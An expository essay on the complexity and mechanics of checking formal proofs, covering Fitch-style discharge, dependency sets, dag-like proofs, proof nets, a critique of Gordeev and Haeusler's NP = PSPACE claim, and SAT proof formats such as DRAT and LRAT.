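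A stack becomes harder to parallelize if the machine using it also has an internal state that changes as it reads. Limaye, Mahajan and Rao describe such machines, in which each input symbol determines whether the machine pushes onto or pops from the stack. Deciding which inputs they accept is complete for NC1, but the stack doesn't add to the difficulty, since machines with a state and no stack are already that hard. Checking whether a cited line is available requires no such state.

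### Reading the proof only once

Parallel circuits read the whole proof at once, but a checker that receives a proof over a network, or directly from a running solver, may be able to read each character only once. The relevant measure is then how much memory the checker needs.

*Recognizing Well-Parenthesized Expressions in the Streaming Model* (Magniez, Mathieu and Nayak, 2014) studies this for brackets. With one type of bracket, a depth counter is enough, and it needs about 30 bits for a billion brackets. With two types, a counter gives the same result for the correct "([])" and the incorrect "([)]". The obvious method keeps every open bracket on a stack, which can grow to half the length of the input. Any deterministic reader needs memory proportional to the input length.

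A reader that makes random choices can work with about √(n log n) bits if it accepts a tiny chance of missing an error, and it never rejects a correct input. It replaces long stretches of the stack with short fingerprints. To compute them, the reader picks a secret random number α and works with remainders modulo a large prime. A round bracket that opens at depth h adds α^h to the fingerprint, and a round bracket that closes from depth h subtracts α^h. Square brackets add nothing. For "([])" the total is α − α = 0, and for "([)]" it is α − α², which is zero only if α is 0 or 1. In longer inputs, a mismatch leaves a polynomial in α with at most n roots, so a prime much larger than n makes an accidental zero very unlikely.

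The algorithm in Magniez and colleagues' preliminary version of 2009 reads n brackets in blocks of √n. It matches what it can inside each block and stores one fingerprint per block for the unmatched opening brackets. A billion brackets therefore need at most about 32,000 fingerprints. At 90 bits each, enough for the depth and a 60-bit prime, they fill about 360 kilobytes, whereas a full stack could reach 62 megabytes.

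Magniez and colleagues also prove that no one-pass method with a comparably small chance of error can use substantially less memory than √(n log n) bits. They conjectured a similar bound for several forward passes, and later work confirmed it. A second pass from end to start, however, reduces the memory to about (log n)² bits, which for a billion brackets is 900 times some constant. The reader can then compress its stack much more heavily, because the pairs of brackets it doesn't compare on the way forward are exactly the pairs it can compare on the way back.

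These bounds carry over to proofs by translating brackets into proof steps. Each round opening bracket becomes the assumption p, and each square one becomes the assumption q. Each closing bracket becomes two steps, the first restating a fixed axiom t and the second closing the assumption with p→t for a round bracket or q→t for a square one. The proof is correct exactly when the brackets match, and it cites no earlier lines by number. A one-pass checker therefore needs about √n memory just to confirm that each closing step closes the right assumption, or linear memory if it makes no random choices.

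Such a checker needs more memory for line references than for scope, because it can't go back to look up a premise. Suppose each of the first n lines assumes either p or ¬p, and every later line states p and cites one of them. The proof is correct if none of the cited lines is ¬p. This is the set-disjointness problem from communication complexity, and a classical lower bound for it implies that the checker needs about one bit of memory per assumption. Random choices don't help, and neither does a fixed number of extra passes in either direction. Reading backwards therefore saves memory when matching subproof boundaries, but not when storing premises.

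A one-pass checker can save memory by discarding a subproof's lines as soon as the subproof closes. In the eight-line example, it holds five lines after reading line 5, but only lines 1, 2 and 6 after line 6, and only line 8 at the end. If it stores only the available lines, it needs no separate scope test, because an unavailable line won't be in memory when a later step cites it. The memory it needs then depends on the largest number of lines available at any one time, which can be far smaller than the number of lines in the proof.

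A checker that can search the proof file freely doesn't need much memory. Magniez and colleagues point out that logarithmic memory is then enough for any fixed number of bracket types, because the checker can go through the nesting levels one at a time. Checking whether a cited line is still available is even simpler. The checker rereads the lines between the cited line and the citing line, keeping track of a few positions and a depth counter, which meets Van Gelder's logarithmic-space standard. This takes more time, since the checker may reread the same lines for many citations.

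Reading only a sample of the marks would take even less work. *Query Complexity of Testing Structured Parenthesis Languages* (2026) studies testers that must accept balanced strings and reject strings that are far from balanced, meaning that a fixed fraction of the characters would have to change to balance them. For one type of bracket, a constant number of samples is enough. For two or more types, the paper proves that a tester needs at least on the order of n^(2/5) samples for a string of length n, and n^(1/2) if it must choose all the positions in advance. These testers are no use for checking proofs, because they may accept a string that is only nearly balanced. A proof with a million correct lines and one citation into a closed subproof is very close to a correct proof, but that one citation can be enough to prove anything.

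## Checking that an assumption is properly discharged

A proof can avoid every unavailable line and still go wrong at the step that closes a subproof:

```
1  | p        assumption
   |---
2  | | q      assumption
   | |---
3  p→q        →I 1–2
```

Lines 1 to 2 begin with p and end with q, as →I seems to require, but p→q is false when p is true and q is false. The step fails because q belongs to the inner subproof and rests on that subproof's assumption, which line 3 doesn't discharge. The checker therefore has to check the subproof as a unit at a discharge step.

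### What each rule requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual rules in Fitch's style. In the list below, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

- Conditional proof (→I) concludes A→B. The subproof must begin with A and contain B.
- Proof by contradiction (¬I) concludes ¬A. The subproof must begin with A and contain both some formula B and its negation ¬B.
- Proof by cases (∨E) concludes C from A∨B. One subproof must begin with A and another with B, and both must contain C.
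- The "there is" rule (∃E) concludes C from ∃xF(x). The subproof must begin with F(a), where a is a name for the unknown thing, and contain C. The name a must not appear in C.
- The "for all" rule (∀I) concludes ∀xF(x). The subproof must introduce a name a, assume nothing about it, and contain F(a).

A subproof "contains" a line only if the line is at the subproof's own depth, which rules out the faulty proof above. For conditional proof, contradiction and cases, the checker needs only the opening assumption and the one or two lines the rule uses, because it checks the steps in between separately. The rules for ∃ and ∀ also restrict where the name a may occur, and checking that restriction requires more information.

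A system can work with fewer discharge rules. If →I is the only one, reasoning by cases becomes an ordinary inference, as in Bonet and Buss's systems. The checker then has only one kind of discharge to test, and the encyclopedia suggests that students may find such a system easier to learn.

### Assumptions used several times or not at all

Because Gentzen's trees need a separate copy of an assumption for each use, one discharge may have to withdraw several copies at once. Restall (2023), in *Structural Rules in Natural Deduction with Alternatives*, gives this example:

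```
p→(p→q)    p [1]
---------------- →E
      p→q              p [1]
      ---------------------- →E
                 q
             --------- →I (1)
                p→q
```

Both copies of p are marked with the numeral 1, so the last step discharges both. If one had no numeral, the conclusion would still depend on p.

Logicians call a discharge vacuous if the proof never used the assumption. For example, one can assume p, infer q→p without using q, and then discharge p to get p→(q→p). Gentzen's rules let a step discharge any number of copies of an assumption, including none. He defended the vacuous case in a 1936 paper, which Szabo translated into English in *Gentzen's Consistency Proofs* (1967). Gentzen argued that a true statement is also true on any further assumption. Requiring a real dependence would cause difficulties, because a proof can appear to use an assumption without depending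 on it.

Lemmon's textbook illustrates the difficulty. It bans vacuous discharge, according to *Logic Primer*, a later textbook in the same style, so getting from p to q→p takes a detour:

```
{1}     1  p       assumption
{2}     2  q       assumption
{1,2}   3  p∧q     ∧I 1, 2
{1,2}   4  p       ∧E 3
{1}     5  q→p     →I 2, 4
```

Lines 3 and 4 serve only to add 2 to the dependency set, by joining q to p and then removing it. Since a detour like this is always possible, the ban makes proofs longer without preventing any conclusion. The last line of the proof in *Logic Primer* mistakenly has "discharge 1" instead of "discharge 2". A checker would detect the error, because removing 1 from {1,2} leaves {2}, and the printed set is {1}.

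The ban does matter in some logics. Restall begins with a small system that has rules only for "if" and "not", where Lemmon's detour isn't possible. Allowing both vacuous discharge and the discharge of several copies gives intuitionistic logic, if the system also lets a contradiction imply anything. Banning only vacuous discharge leads to relevant logic, banning only multiple discharge gives affine logic, and banning both gives linear logic. Relevant and linear logic also require dropping the rule that a contradiction implies anything. A checker can detect vacuous discharge by testing whether the assumption is in the premise's dependency set. To detect multiple discharge, it needs lists with repetitions, which Restall uses, because a set doesn't record how often the proof used an assumption.

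When an author assumes the same formula twice, the checker also needs to know which copy a step discharges:

```
{1}   1  x=0          assumption
{2}   2  x=0          assumption
{1}   3  x=0 → x=0    →I 2, 1
{}    4  x=0 → x=0    →I 2, 2
```

Lines 3 and 4 have the same formula, and both discharge assumption 2. But the second half of line 3 comes from line 1, so line 3 still depends on assumption 1, while line 4 depends on no assumptions. The numerals in Gentzen's trees show which copies of an assumption each step discharges. In ordinary logic, a checker could ignore the numerals and have each discharge remove every copy of the formula, which is sound because the copies make the same claim. In linear logic, a step may discharge only one copy, so the checker needs the numeral to identify it.

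### Generalizing from an assumption about x

The best-known error with variables is to assume that x is 0 and conclude that every number is 0. Many textbooks let an author apply ∀I directly to a line about x, without a separate subproof, and the example does the same. The rule ∀E applies a general statement to one instance.

```
1  | x=0                   assumption
   |-----
2  | ∀y (y=0)              ∀I 1
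3  x=0 → ∀y (y=0)          →I 1–2
4  ∀x (x=0 → ∀y (y=0))     ∀I 3
5  0=0 → ∀y (y=0)          ∀E 4
6  0=0                     axiom
7  ∀y (y=0)                →E 5, 6
8  1=0                     ∀E 7
```

Only line 2 is wrong. It violates Gentzen's side condition for ∀I, that the variable must not occur in any assumption on which the premise depends. Its premise, line 1, depends on x=0, which contains x. Line 2 still passes the lookup, because its formula has the right form, and the scope test, because line 1 is still available. Line 4 also generalizes over x, but correctly, since line 3 depends on no assumptions.

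Generalizing while an assumption is open can be sound. For example, a proof can assume z=0, derive x·z=0, generalize to ∀x (x·z=0), and discharge the assumption to conclude that if z is 0, every number times z is 0. The generalization is sound because x does not occur in the assumption, so x is still arbitrary.

To tell these cases apart, the checker must know every assumption the premise depends on. Suppose line 1 assumes x=0, line 900 derives x+x=x, and line 901 generalizes to "every number added to itself gives itself". Lines 900 and 901 fit the form of the rule, but the assumption that makes the step wrong is on line 1. If the checker looks at 49 of 50 open assumptions, it may miss the one about x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this search takes a lot of time in a long proof.

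Some textbooks use a stricter rule than necessary, forbidding the variable in any open assumption, even one that the premise doesn't depend on. For example, an author who has assumed x=0 may want to generalize the axiom x=x, which doesn't use that assumption. Gentzen's condition allows this, but under the stricter rule the author must choose a different variable. The advantage of the stricter rule is that the checker needs only the open subproofs and doesn't have to work out dependencies.

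Fitch restricts which formulas may cross the bar of a named subproof, so the checker applies the test earlier, when a formula enters the subproof. To reach line 2 this way, the author would open a subproof for x and bring in x=0, which the checker would reject because it contains x. The checker can compare each incoming formula with the names beside the bars that the formula crosses, so the ∀I step needs no search.

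For ∃E, the name a must not occur in ∃xF(x), in C, or in any assumption other than F(a) that C depends on. If a could occur in C, one could infer "a is even" from "some number is even", and then infer "every number is even".

The conditions on variables have proved difficult to state correctly for a formal system. Gentzen thought that mathematical proofs meet them automatically, because the variable has no reason to appear in the other formulas, and that may be true of careful mathematicians. Textbooks that, like Suppes's, go straight from ∃xF(x) to F(a) have to restrict generalization to compensate. According to the encyclopedia, several editions of Irving Copi's 1954 textbook gave different incorrect versions of the restrictions. Kit Fine later published a simple procedure for checking such proofs, using a diagram of how the names depend on one another.

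### Dependency sets make discharge local

If every line carries its dependency set, the checker can test a discharge without going through the subproof. An assumption's set contains its own number. An ordinary step takes the union of its premises' sets, and a discharge also deletes the assumption it withdraws. For the running example, this gives the sets shown earlier, ending with the empty set that a theorem needs:

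```
1  p→q                        {1}
2  q→r                        {2}
3  p                          {3}
4  q                          {1} ∪ {3}      =  {1,3}
5  r                          {2} ∪ {1,3}    =  {1,2,3}
6  p→r                        {1,2,3} − {3}  =  {1,2}
7  (q→r)→(p→r)                {1,2} − {2}    =  {1}
8  (p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r))        {1} − {1}      =  {}
```

At line 6, the checker confirms that line 3 is an assumption, that its formula p is the first half of p→r, that line 5's formula is the second half, and that {1,2} is line 5's assumption set without 3. It reads only lines 3, 5 and 6. The set written at a line may include extra assumptions, since they only weaken the line, but it must not omit any that the line depends on.

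A proof by cases needs more care. The checker deletes A only from the set of the line that derives C from A, and B only from the set of the line that derives C from B. It then takes the union of the two results and the set of A∨B. The faulty proof of (p∨q)→p shows why this matters. That proof assumed p∨q on line 1, p on line 2 and q on line 3, and then repeated p in the second case. In both cases, therefore, p has the set {2}. After the cases step, the set is

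{1} ∪ ({2} − {2}) ∪ ({2} − {3}) = {1,2},

and discharging p∨q leaves {2}. The final line then means that (p∨q)→p follows from p, which is correct but isn't the theorem that the author wanted. A checker that first combined all the sets and then deleted 2 and 3 would be left with {1}, and would accept the false theorem.

As this example shows, dependency sets also make the scope test unnecessary, because a step that cites a line from a closed subproof inherits that line's assumptions. *Logic Primer* uses this to shorten proofs. To get both p→q and p→r from p→(q∧r), a proof with nested subproofs has to assume p twice and takes ten lines. With dependency sets, the proof takes eight lines, because its author can derive q∧r once, infer q and discharge p, then return to q∧r, infer r and discharge p again. For instructors who prefer subproofs, the book explains how to turn the sets into a stack like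 the one that tracks open subproofs.

Checking the variable conditions is slightly less local. If a line has the assumption set {1,4,7}, the checker must look up those three assumptions and search each for x. It doesn't have to trace the proof to find them, but it must read more lines when the set is larger.

All these tests are in AC0, except the bracket test for formulas. This bound is derived here, not taken from a publication. Each set can be represented as a row of bits, with one bit for each assumption in the proof. Each bit of a union is the OR of the corresponding bits in the premises' rows, and a deletion sets one bit to 0. An AC0 circuit can do this for all lines at once. It can also search all the assumptions for a variable in parallel, if free and bound variables use different letters.

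### What the sets cost

The sets in the running example have 11 entries in total. A proof with n lines and k assumptions can require up to n times k entries. If a 10,000-line proof begins with 1,000 assumptions and every other line rests on all of them, the sets have 9,001,000 entries. They fill about 35 megabytes when written as numbers with commas, but only 1.25 megabytes when stored as rows of bits. The proof without them takes half a megabyte at 50 characters a line. Most proofs need far less space for the sets, since a typical line rests on only some of the assumptions.

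Dependency sets abbreviate sequents, and in Gentzen's 1936 paper every line is a sequent with its assumptions written out. With the sign ⊢ for "follows", line 5 of the running example becomes

p→q, q→r, p ⊢ r.

Gentzen's reason was that you can't describe the full meaning of a statement in a proof without stating which assumptions it depends on. His example, from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, is the statement that d does not divide a!+1 (a! is the product of the numbers from 1 to a). At that point in the proof, the statement depends on three assumptions: that no number from 2 to n divides a!+1, that n+1 doesn't either, and that d lies between 2 and n+1. The last line of a proof in this notation has nothing to the left of the sign.

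Because the assumptions are written out, the checker can test the condition on variables by reading the line. For ∀I, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Gentzen formal system* bans the variable from the list on the left and from the conclusion. But repeating the assumptions makes the notation long. If each assumption in the 10,000-line proof has 20 characters, the lists take about 180 megabytes. Suppes's numbers avoid this repetition.

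### A false line can be a correct step

Gentzen's version of Euclid's proof also contains a plainly false line. For a = 3, a!+1 is 7. The proof has already established that either some prime larger than 3 is at most 7, or no number from 2 to 7 divides 7. To rule out the second possibility, Gentzen assumes it. Since 7 is one of those numbers, it follows that 7 does not divide 7. This contradicts the fact that 7 does divide 7, so he discharges the assumption and keeps the first possibility.

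A checker that tests whether each line is true would reject the proof at "7 does not divide 7", although the step is correct and necessary to the argument. The same thing happens in proofs by cases. If a proof treats even and odd numbers separately, then for any particular number one of the two assumptions is false, and many lines that follow from it may be false too.

The checker should instead ask whether the line's assumptions could all be true while its formula is false. The line "7 does not divide 7" passes this test because its assumption cannot be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, Gentzen's 1935 consistency proof for arithmetic established that no line derivable in his notation has true assumptions and a false conclusion.

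Once each line includes its assumptions, a checker can test whether the line is true without rejecting good proofs. Gentzen had noted in his earlier paper that replacing each formula by "if the assumptions hold, then the formula holds" gives lines that are true in themselves, such as "If no number from 2 to 7 divides 7, then 7 does not divide 7". But a checker that tests only for truth would still accept "3 is prime, therefore 7 is prime", where both statements are true but the second does not follow from the first. It would also accept a proof consisting only of the theorem itself. The checker must therefore also confirm that each line follows from the lines it cites.

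## Checking proofs in which one subproof is used several times

In Fitch's notation, steps outside a closed subproof may not cite the lines inside it. Dag-like natural deduction drops this restriction. Its proofs look like Gentzen's trees, except that a derived formula may be a premise of several later steps. Several paths can then lead from a line to the conclusion, and an assumption discharged on one path may stay open on another.

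A longer version of the running example shows the problem:

```
1  p→q              assumption
2  q→r              assumption
3  p                assumption
4  q                →E 1, 3
5  r                →E 2, 4
6  p→r              →I 5
7  (p→r)→(r→s)      assumption
8  r→s              →E 6, 7
9  s                →E 5, 8
```

Line 5 is a premise of both line 6 and line 9. The path 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 goes through line 6, which discharges p, but the path 3, 4, 5, 9 bypasses line 6, so s still depends on p. A checker that simply crossed p off at line 6 would accept that s follows from lines 1, 2 and 7. But if p, q, r and s are all false, those three lines are true and s is false.

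### Threads and open assumptions

Jeřábek's *A simplified lower bound for implicational logic* (2024) defines correctness for proofs whose only connective is →. A line with no premises is an assumption, called a leaf. A line with one premise comes from →I, and a line with two comes from →E. The conclusion, called the root, is the only line that is not a premise of another line.

A thread is a path that starts at a leaf and follows the steps downwards, and it is maximal if it ends at the root. A thread that starts at the formula α is discharged if it passes through an →I step whose conclusion has the form α→β. The derivation proves its conclusion if every maximal thread is discharged. Otherwise the conclusion follows from the leaves of the undischarged maximal threads. A step that concludes α→β discharges every copy of α above it, so there are no numerals to match.

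Going through the threads one at a time can take exponentially long, because a dag-like proof has as many maximal threads as its tree-like version has leaves. The checker can instead compute a set A_v for each line v, working downwards:

- If v is a leaf, A_v contains only the formula of v.
- If v is α→β and comes from line u by →I, A_v is A_u without α.
- If v comes from lines u and w by →E, A_v is the union of A_u and A_w.

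The sets A_v are the dependency sets of a linear proof, except that the author hasn't written them down. By induction, A_v contains exactly the starting formulas of the undischarged threads that end in v. The proof is therefore correct if the set at the root is empty.

With line numbers standing for the assumed formulas, the example gives:

```
line   4      5        6      8        9
A_v    1,3    1,2,3    1,2    1,2,7    1,2,3,7
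```

Line 6 no longer depends on assumption 3, but line 9 does because it also uses line 5. A tenth line, p→s by →I, would discharge p on both paths.

For a proof with n lines and k different assumptions, the computation takes about n times k bit operations once the checker has numbered the formulas.

### Why the check is a search for a path

The assumption α is still open at the end exactly when some path from a leaf α to the root avoids every →I step that discharges α. A checker can test this by deleting those steps and searching the remaining directed graph for a path from a leaf α to the root.

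A nondeterministic machine can guess the leaf and then the path, one step at a time. It stores only a few positions in the proof and rereads the formulas to compare them. This detects incorrect proofs, but to accept a correct one, the machine must establish that no such path exists. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved in the 1980s that NL machines can do that too, so the whole check is in NL.

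It is also as hard as any problem in NL. Neither this result nor the NL bound seems to be in the literature, but both follow from the definitions. Take a street map without loops, which is still an NL-complete case, and write t for the theorem p→p. Each corner becomes a line that states t. If streets lead into a corner from corners u and w, the proof gets two lines:

```
t→t     →I from the line for u
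t       →E from the line for w and the line above
```

The →I step discharges nothing, because no leaf states t. The new line therefore has an open assumption exactly when the line for u or the line for w has one. A corner with no incoming streets gets an assumption-free proof of t. A corner with only one uses that proof as its second premise, and a corner with more than two repeats the construction.

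The starting corner is treated differently. From t the proof infers q→t, then assumes q and infers t again, so this second t depends on q. The line for every corner that can be reached from the start then depends on q too. If the line for the destination is the conclusion, the proof is correct exactly when no route leads there from the start. Because Jeřábek's definition allows only one unused line, the remaining lines must also be used in deriving the conclusion, through a step that discharges q.

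In a tree-like proof, each leaf starts only one maximal thread, which the checker can follow without guessing, so logarithmic space (L) is enough. Sharing subproofs makes the check harder only if L and NL are different, which nobody has proved. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results found by an OpenAI model, includes a proof that random choices add no power to logarithmic-space computation, but no result on L and NL. An author can avoid the path search by writing A_v on every line, which makes the check local again.

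### Proof nets have the same difficulty

In linear logic, a proof must use each assumption exactly once. Linear logic's proof nets are graphs built from small pieces called links, and a graph can fail to be a proof even when every link in it is well formed.

Here a⊥ is the negation of a, and an axiom link connects the two. The connective ⊗, a kind of "and", joins two formulas that have separate proofs, while ⅋, a kind of "or" called par, joins two formulas from the same proof. Linear logic defines "A implies B" as A⊥⅋B, so a ⅋ link corresponds to discharging an assumption. Joining the two ends of an axiom link with a ⅋ link gives a⊥⅋a, or "a implies a", which is a theorem. Changing only that bottom link to a ⊗ link gives a⊥⊗a, which isn't a theorem.

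Vincent Danos and Laurent Regnier found a test that distinguishes them, which *A Note on Switching Conditions for the Generalized Logical Connectives* (2018) restates. A graph is a proof if deleting one of the two edges that lead up to the premises of each ⅋ link leaves it connected and without cycles, whichever edges are chosen. The ⊗ graph has no edges to delete, so the cycle closed by its axiom link remains, whereas either deletion in the ⅋ graph breaks the cycle.

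A graph with 30 ⅋ links has over a billion choices of deletions, but a checker needn't try them all. Jacobé de Naurois and Mogbil (2011), in *Correctness of linear logic proof structures is NL-complete*, show that the problem is in NL, the same class as the dag-like check. Nguyễn (2020) points out that there are also linear-time algorithms that rebuild a step-by-step proof as they go. The two results are compatible because linear time limits the total work, while membership in NL limits the memory.

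Proof nets don't share lines, since each formula is a premise of at most one link. The difficulty in checking them is that a ⊗ link needs two separate proofs above it, and the graph doesn't explicitly record whether they are separate. That depends on the rest of the graph.

### A claimed proof that NP equals PSPACE

The most ambitious use of dag-like proofs is a claim about complexity classes. NP contains the problems for which a yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, which seems very hard even though checking a proposed list is easy. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

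Deciding whether a formula is a theorem of implicational minimal logic, the logic of →I and →E alone, is PSPACE-complete. If every theorem had a polynomial-size proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, the proof would be a certificate, and NP would equal PSPACE. Gordeev and Haeusler (2016), in *NP vs PSPACE*, claim that such proofs exist. They start from a tree-like proof of polynomial height with polynomially many different formulas, and merge all lines on the same level that contain the same formula. The number of lines in the merged proof is at most the height times the number of different formulas. With a height of 100 and 1,000 different formulas, the merged proof has at most about 100,000 lines, while the tree could have more than 10^30.

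The count is correct, but merging two lines also joins the paths that run through them. A path can then enter the merged line from one part of the old tree and continue into another part, where no step discharges the path's assumption.

In the 2019 mailing-list exchange *Gordeev and NP = PSPACE again*, Gordeev conceded that the 2016 outline was incomplete but stood by its general plan. Journals published revised versions in 2019 and 2020. In *A Closer Look at Some Recent Proof Compression-Related Claims*, Chavrimootoo, Ferland, Gibson and colleagues (2022) object that the construction covers only formulas whose only connective is →, while the published claim covers all of minimal propositional logic. This gap is real but not decisive, because deciding which of these formulas are provable is already PSPACE-complete.

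Jeřábek goes further and proves that some theorems have no short dag-like proofs if every thread must be discharged. His formulas concern colouring the points of a network so that connected points have different colours. They state that a network of n points and its complement (the network with exactly the missing connections) cannot both be coloured with k colours, where k is the largest whole number below √n. For n = 100 and k = 9, two such colourings would give each of the 100 points a different pair of colours, but there are only 81 pairs.

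Jeřábek converts a proof with t lines into a circuit of size about t³ that has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. The circuit distinguishes networks that can be coloured with k colours from networks whose complement can be coloured with k colours. Pavel Hrubeš and Pavel Pudlák had already shown that such circuits must be exponentially large, so t must be too. For formulas of length m, the proofs need at least 2^(c·m^(1/20)) lines for some constant c. This bound grows slowly at first but eventually exceeds every polynomial. Jeřábek also describes how newer circuit bounds raise the exponent to almost m^(1/3).

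### The reply: only some paths count

Gordeev and Haeusler (2026), in *A note on Jeřábek's paper 'A simplified lower bound for implicational logic'*, reply that their calculus doesn't require every path to be closed, only the "regular" ones. Their example merges two lines that state c→b. In line form, with L and R as names for the formulas on lines 10 and 12, the merged proof is:

```
1   a                      assumption
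2   a→b                    assumption
3   b                      →E 1, 2
4   d                      assumption
5   d→b                    assumption
6   b                      →E 4, 5
7   b                      repeats 3 or 6
8   c→b                    →I 7
9   (a→b)→(c→b)            →I 8
10  a→((a→b)→(c→b))        →I 9         (L)
11  (d→b)→(c→b)            →I 8
12  d→((d→b)→(c→b))        →I 11        (R)
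13  R→(L→s)                assumption
14  L→s                    →E 12, 13
15  s                      →E 10, 14
16  (R→(L→s))→s            →I 15
```

In the original tree, c→b occurs twice, once derived from line 3 and once from line 6, and every path is closed. In the merged proof, the recursion for A_v gives line 7 the assumptions 1, 2, 4 and 5. Line 10 removes 1 and 2 (with the help of line 9) but leaves 4 and 5, while line 12 removes 4 and 5 but leaves 1 and 2. All four are therefore open at line 16. One of the open paths starts at line 1, goes from line 8 to line 11, and includes no step that discharges a.

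The premise chosen for line 7 has to depend on where the path goes next. If line 7 always repeated line 3, L would have a complete proof, but R would still rest on a and a→b. A path through line 9 should come from line 3, and a path through line 11 should come from line 6. These are the regular paths, and all of them are closed. Splitting line 8 back into two lines recovers the tree.

The example is correct, so an open path in a merged proof doesn't always mean that the conclusion is wrong. Gordeev and Haeusler are also right that a lower bound for one calculus doesn't settle whether NP equals PSPACE. Jeřábek himself notes that his formulas have polynomial-size proofs in a stronger system. But merging doesn't shorten the proof in the example, since both versions have 16 lines, and the reply refers readers to another paper for the general definition of "regular".

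### What the regularity condition must guarantee

For NP = PSPACE to follow, the condition has to meet several requirements at once:

- The regular paths must fit together into an ordinary proof. Each →E step needs both premises, and at a merged line, all assumptions on the same continuation must come through the same premise.
- The proof must record which paths are regular in polynomial space, although there can be exponentially many paths.
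- A checker must be able to verify all this in polynomial time.
- Every theorem must have a proof of this kind of polynomial size.

*Proof of NP = coNP = PSPACE* (Gordeev and Haeusler, 2023) gives the fullest definition, which adds a table to the proof. Each entry in the table covers a merged line, the step that leaves it, a later step on the path and an assumption, and lists the premises from which the path may enter the merged line. No list may be empty, and a premise that a nearer step allows must also be allowed by the steps further down. The nearest step is therefore the strictest, so the choice of premise depends only on the two steps directly below the merged line and, possibly, on the assumption. In the example, these two steps go from line 7 to line 8 and from line 8 to line 9 or 11.

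This definition doesn't support the claim, for reasons that don't seem to have been published. Suppose first that the choice is the same for every assumption. We can then copy each line once for every pair of steps that may follow it, and give each copy of a merged line a single allowed premise. This turns a proof with N lines into one with at most N³ lines, in which every thread is discharged. Jeřábek's exponential bound applies to the new proof, so N is at least the cube root of that bound, which is still exponential.

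Now suppose that the choice may differ between assumptions, as the definition allows. Then one can "prove" any statement p. Write m for (p→p)→p, and take two derivations of p:

- The first assumes p and infers (m→m)→p. It proves m→m by assuming m and discharging it, and then infers p. Here p stays open and m is discharged.
- The second assumes m. It proves p→p by assuming p and discharging it, and then infers p. Here m stays open and p is discharged.

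Suppose we merge the two conclusions and let the table send paths from p through the second derivation and paths from m through the first. The two open paths are then not regular, so all the regular paths are closed. After we add a repetition and a final →I step, which the definition needs for technical reasons, the definition accepts c→p as a theorem for arbitrary c and p. Neither derivation proves p without an assumption, but the table selects from each only the half whose assumption is discharged.

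A different definition could let the choice depend on steps much further down. The copying argument might then need exponentially many lines, so Jeřábek's bound would no longer apply automatically. But the checker would have to check that no path reaches a merged line with no allowed premise left, and there may be exponentially many paths.

### An objection from classical logic

Jeřábek also reports a separate objection, which he credits to an anonymous source. Merging lines changes the shape of a proof but adds no new formulas, so if all the formulas in the tree are shallow (they nest implications only to a fixed depth), all the formulas in the merged proof are shallow too.

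The objection uses the pigeonhole principle, which says that n+1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n. A version of it with shallow formulas has a tree-like proof of polynomial height and exponential size that also uses only shallow formulas. If merging worked as claimed, this version would have a polynomial-size proof with shallow formulas, which one could convert into a classical proof. Paul Beame and colleagues proved in 1992 that no such proof exists.

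This argument does not depend on any special features of minimal logic. It also covers regular proofs in which the choice of premise is the same for every assumption, because copying lines adds no new formulas there either. Jeřábek only sketches the argument.

### What Lean has checked

Haeusler wrote in *Gordeev and NP = PSPACE again* (July 2019) that he and his students were formalizing their version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and would publish each part only after Lean had checked it. A year later, after the second journal article had appeared, Klimpel asked in *Foundational Challenge* (2020) what had happened to the plan.

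In the latest paper in this series, *From Dag-Like Proofs to Boolean Circuits in Lean* (2026), Saraiva and Haeusler use merged proofs with extra edges that record which path each line came from before the merging. A function called Flow follows these records and computes the open assumptions separately for each route. They cite earlier work, partly in Lean, for the theorem that merging produces a valid structure of this kind. They also state that Flow takes polynomial time, but this needs an argument, because Flow keeps a separate entry for each combination of open assumptions and remaining route, and the number of routes can grow exponentially.

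Saraiva and Haeusler's Lean code proves less than the NP = PSPACE claim needs. It shows that a circuit correctly evaluates any one choice of paths through a grid of formulas, but it connects this circuit to actual proofs only when they are trees with no merged lines. It doesn't include the Flow condition for merged proofs. To accept a proof, the circuit must output 1 for every one of exponentially many choices of paths. They say that this is a specification and not an efficient procedure.

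They add that Jeřábek's result concerns a different kind of compression. That is true of his comparison between dag-like and tree-like proofs, but his lower bound covers any dag-like proof in which all threads are discharged, regardless of how it was produced. The extra edges can avoid the bound only if they allow shorter proofs than ordinary sharing does, and the Lean code doesn't yet cover any proof with such edges.

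## Checking steps that do not name their premises

A proof line can state a conclusion without naming its premises, and the checker then has to search for them. SAT solvers can record the same inferences with or without line references, so comparing the two kinds of proof shows how much work the search adds.

### Reverse unit propagation

A modern solver guesses values for some variables and works out what follows. When a clause becomes false, the solver learns a new clause that rules out the combination of guesses responsible, and carries on. Van Gelder's reverse unit propagation (RUP) format, which generalizes a 2003 idea of Goldberg and Novikov, lists the learned clauses and nothing else. To check one of them, the checker does the following:

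1. It assumes that every literal in the new clause is false.
2. It looks for a clause in which all literals but one are false and the remaining one has no value yet. That literal must be true, so the checker gives it that value.
3. It repeats step 2 until some clause has only false literals, or until no more values follow.

If some clause has only false literals, the assumption in step 1 contradicts the earlier clauses, so the new clause follows from them. If propagation stops before that, the checker rejects the line, even though the clause may still follow. For example, x∨y, x∨¬y, ¬x∨y and ¬x∨¬y contradict one another, but a proof can't add the empty clause immediately. There is nothing to assume in step 1 and no clause with a single literal to start from in step 2, so the proof has to add a clause such as x first.

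### One refutation in two formats

DRAT, for years the only format that the SAT Competition accepted, extends RUP with deletions and with one further rule, RAT, which comes up below. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, present LRAT, which numbers the clauses and adds line references called hints. Here is a refutation of the same four clauses in both formats:

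```
                  DRAT         LRAT
add x             1 0          5 1 0 1 2 0
delete x∨¬y       d 1 -2 0     5 d 2 0
add (empty)       0            6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The 1 and 2 stand for the variables x and y, a minus sign means "not", and 0 ends a list. The first LRAT line adds x as clause 5, with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. Deleting x∨¬y saves memory, since it adds nothing once x is known.

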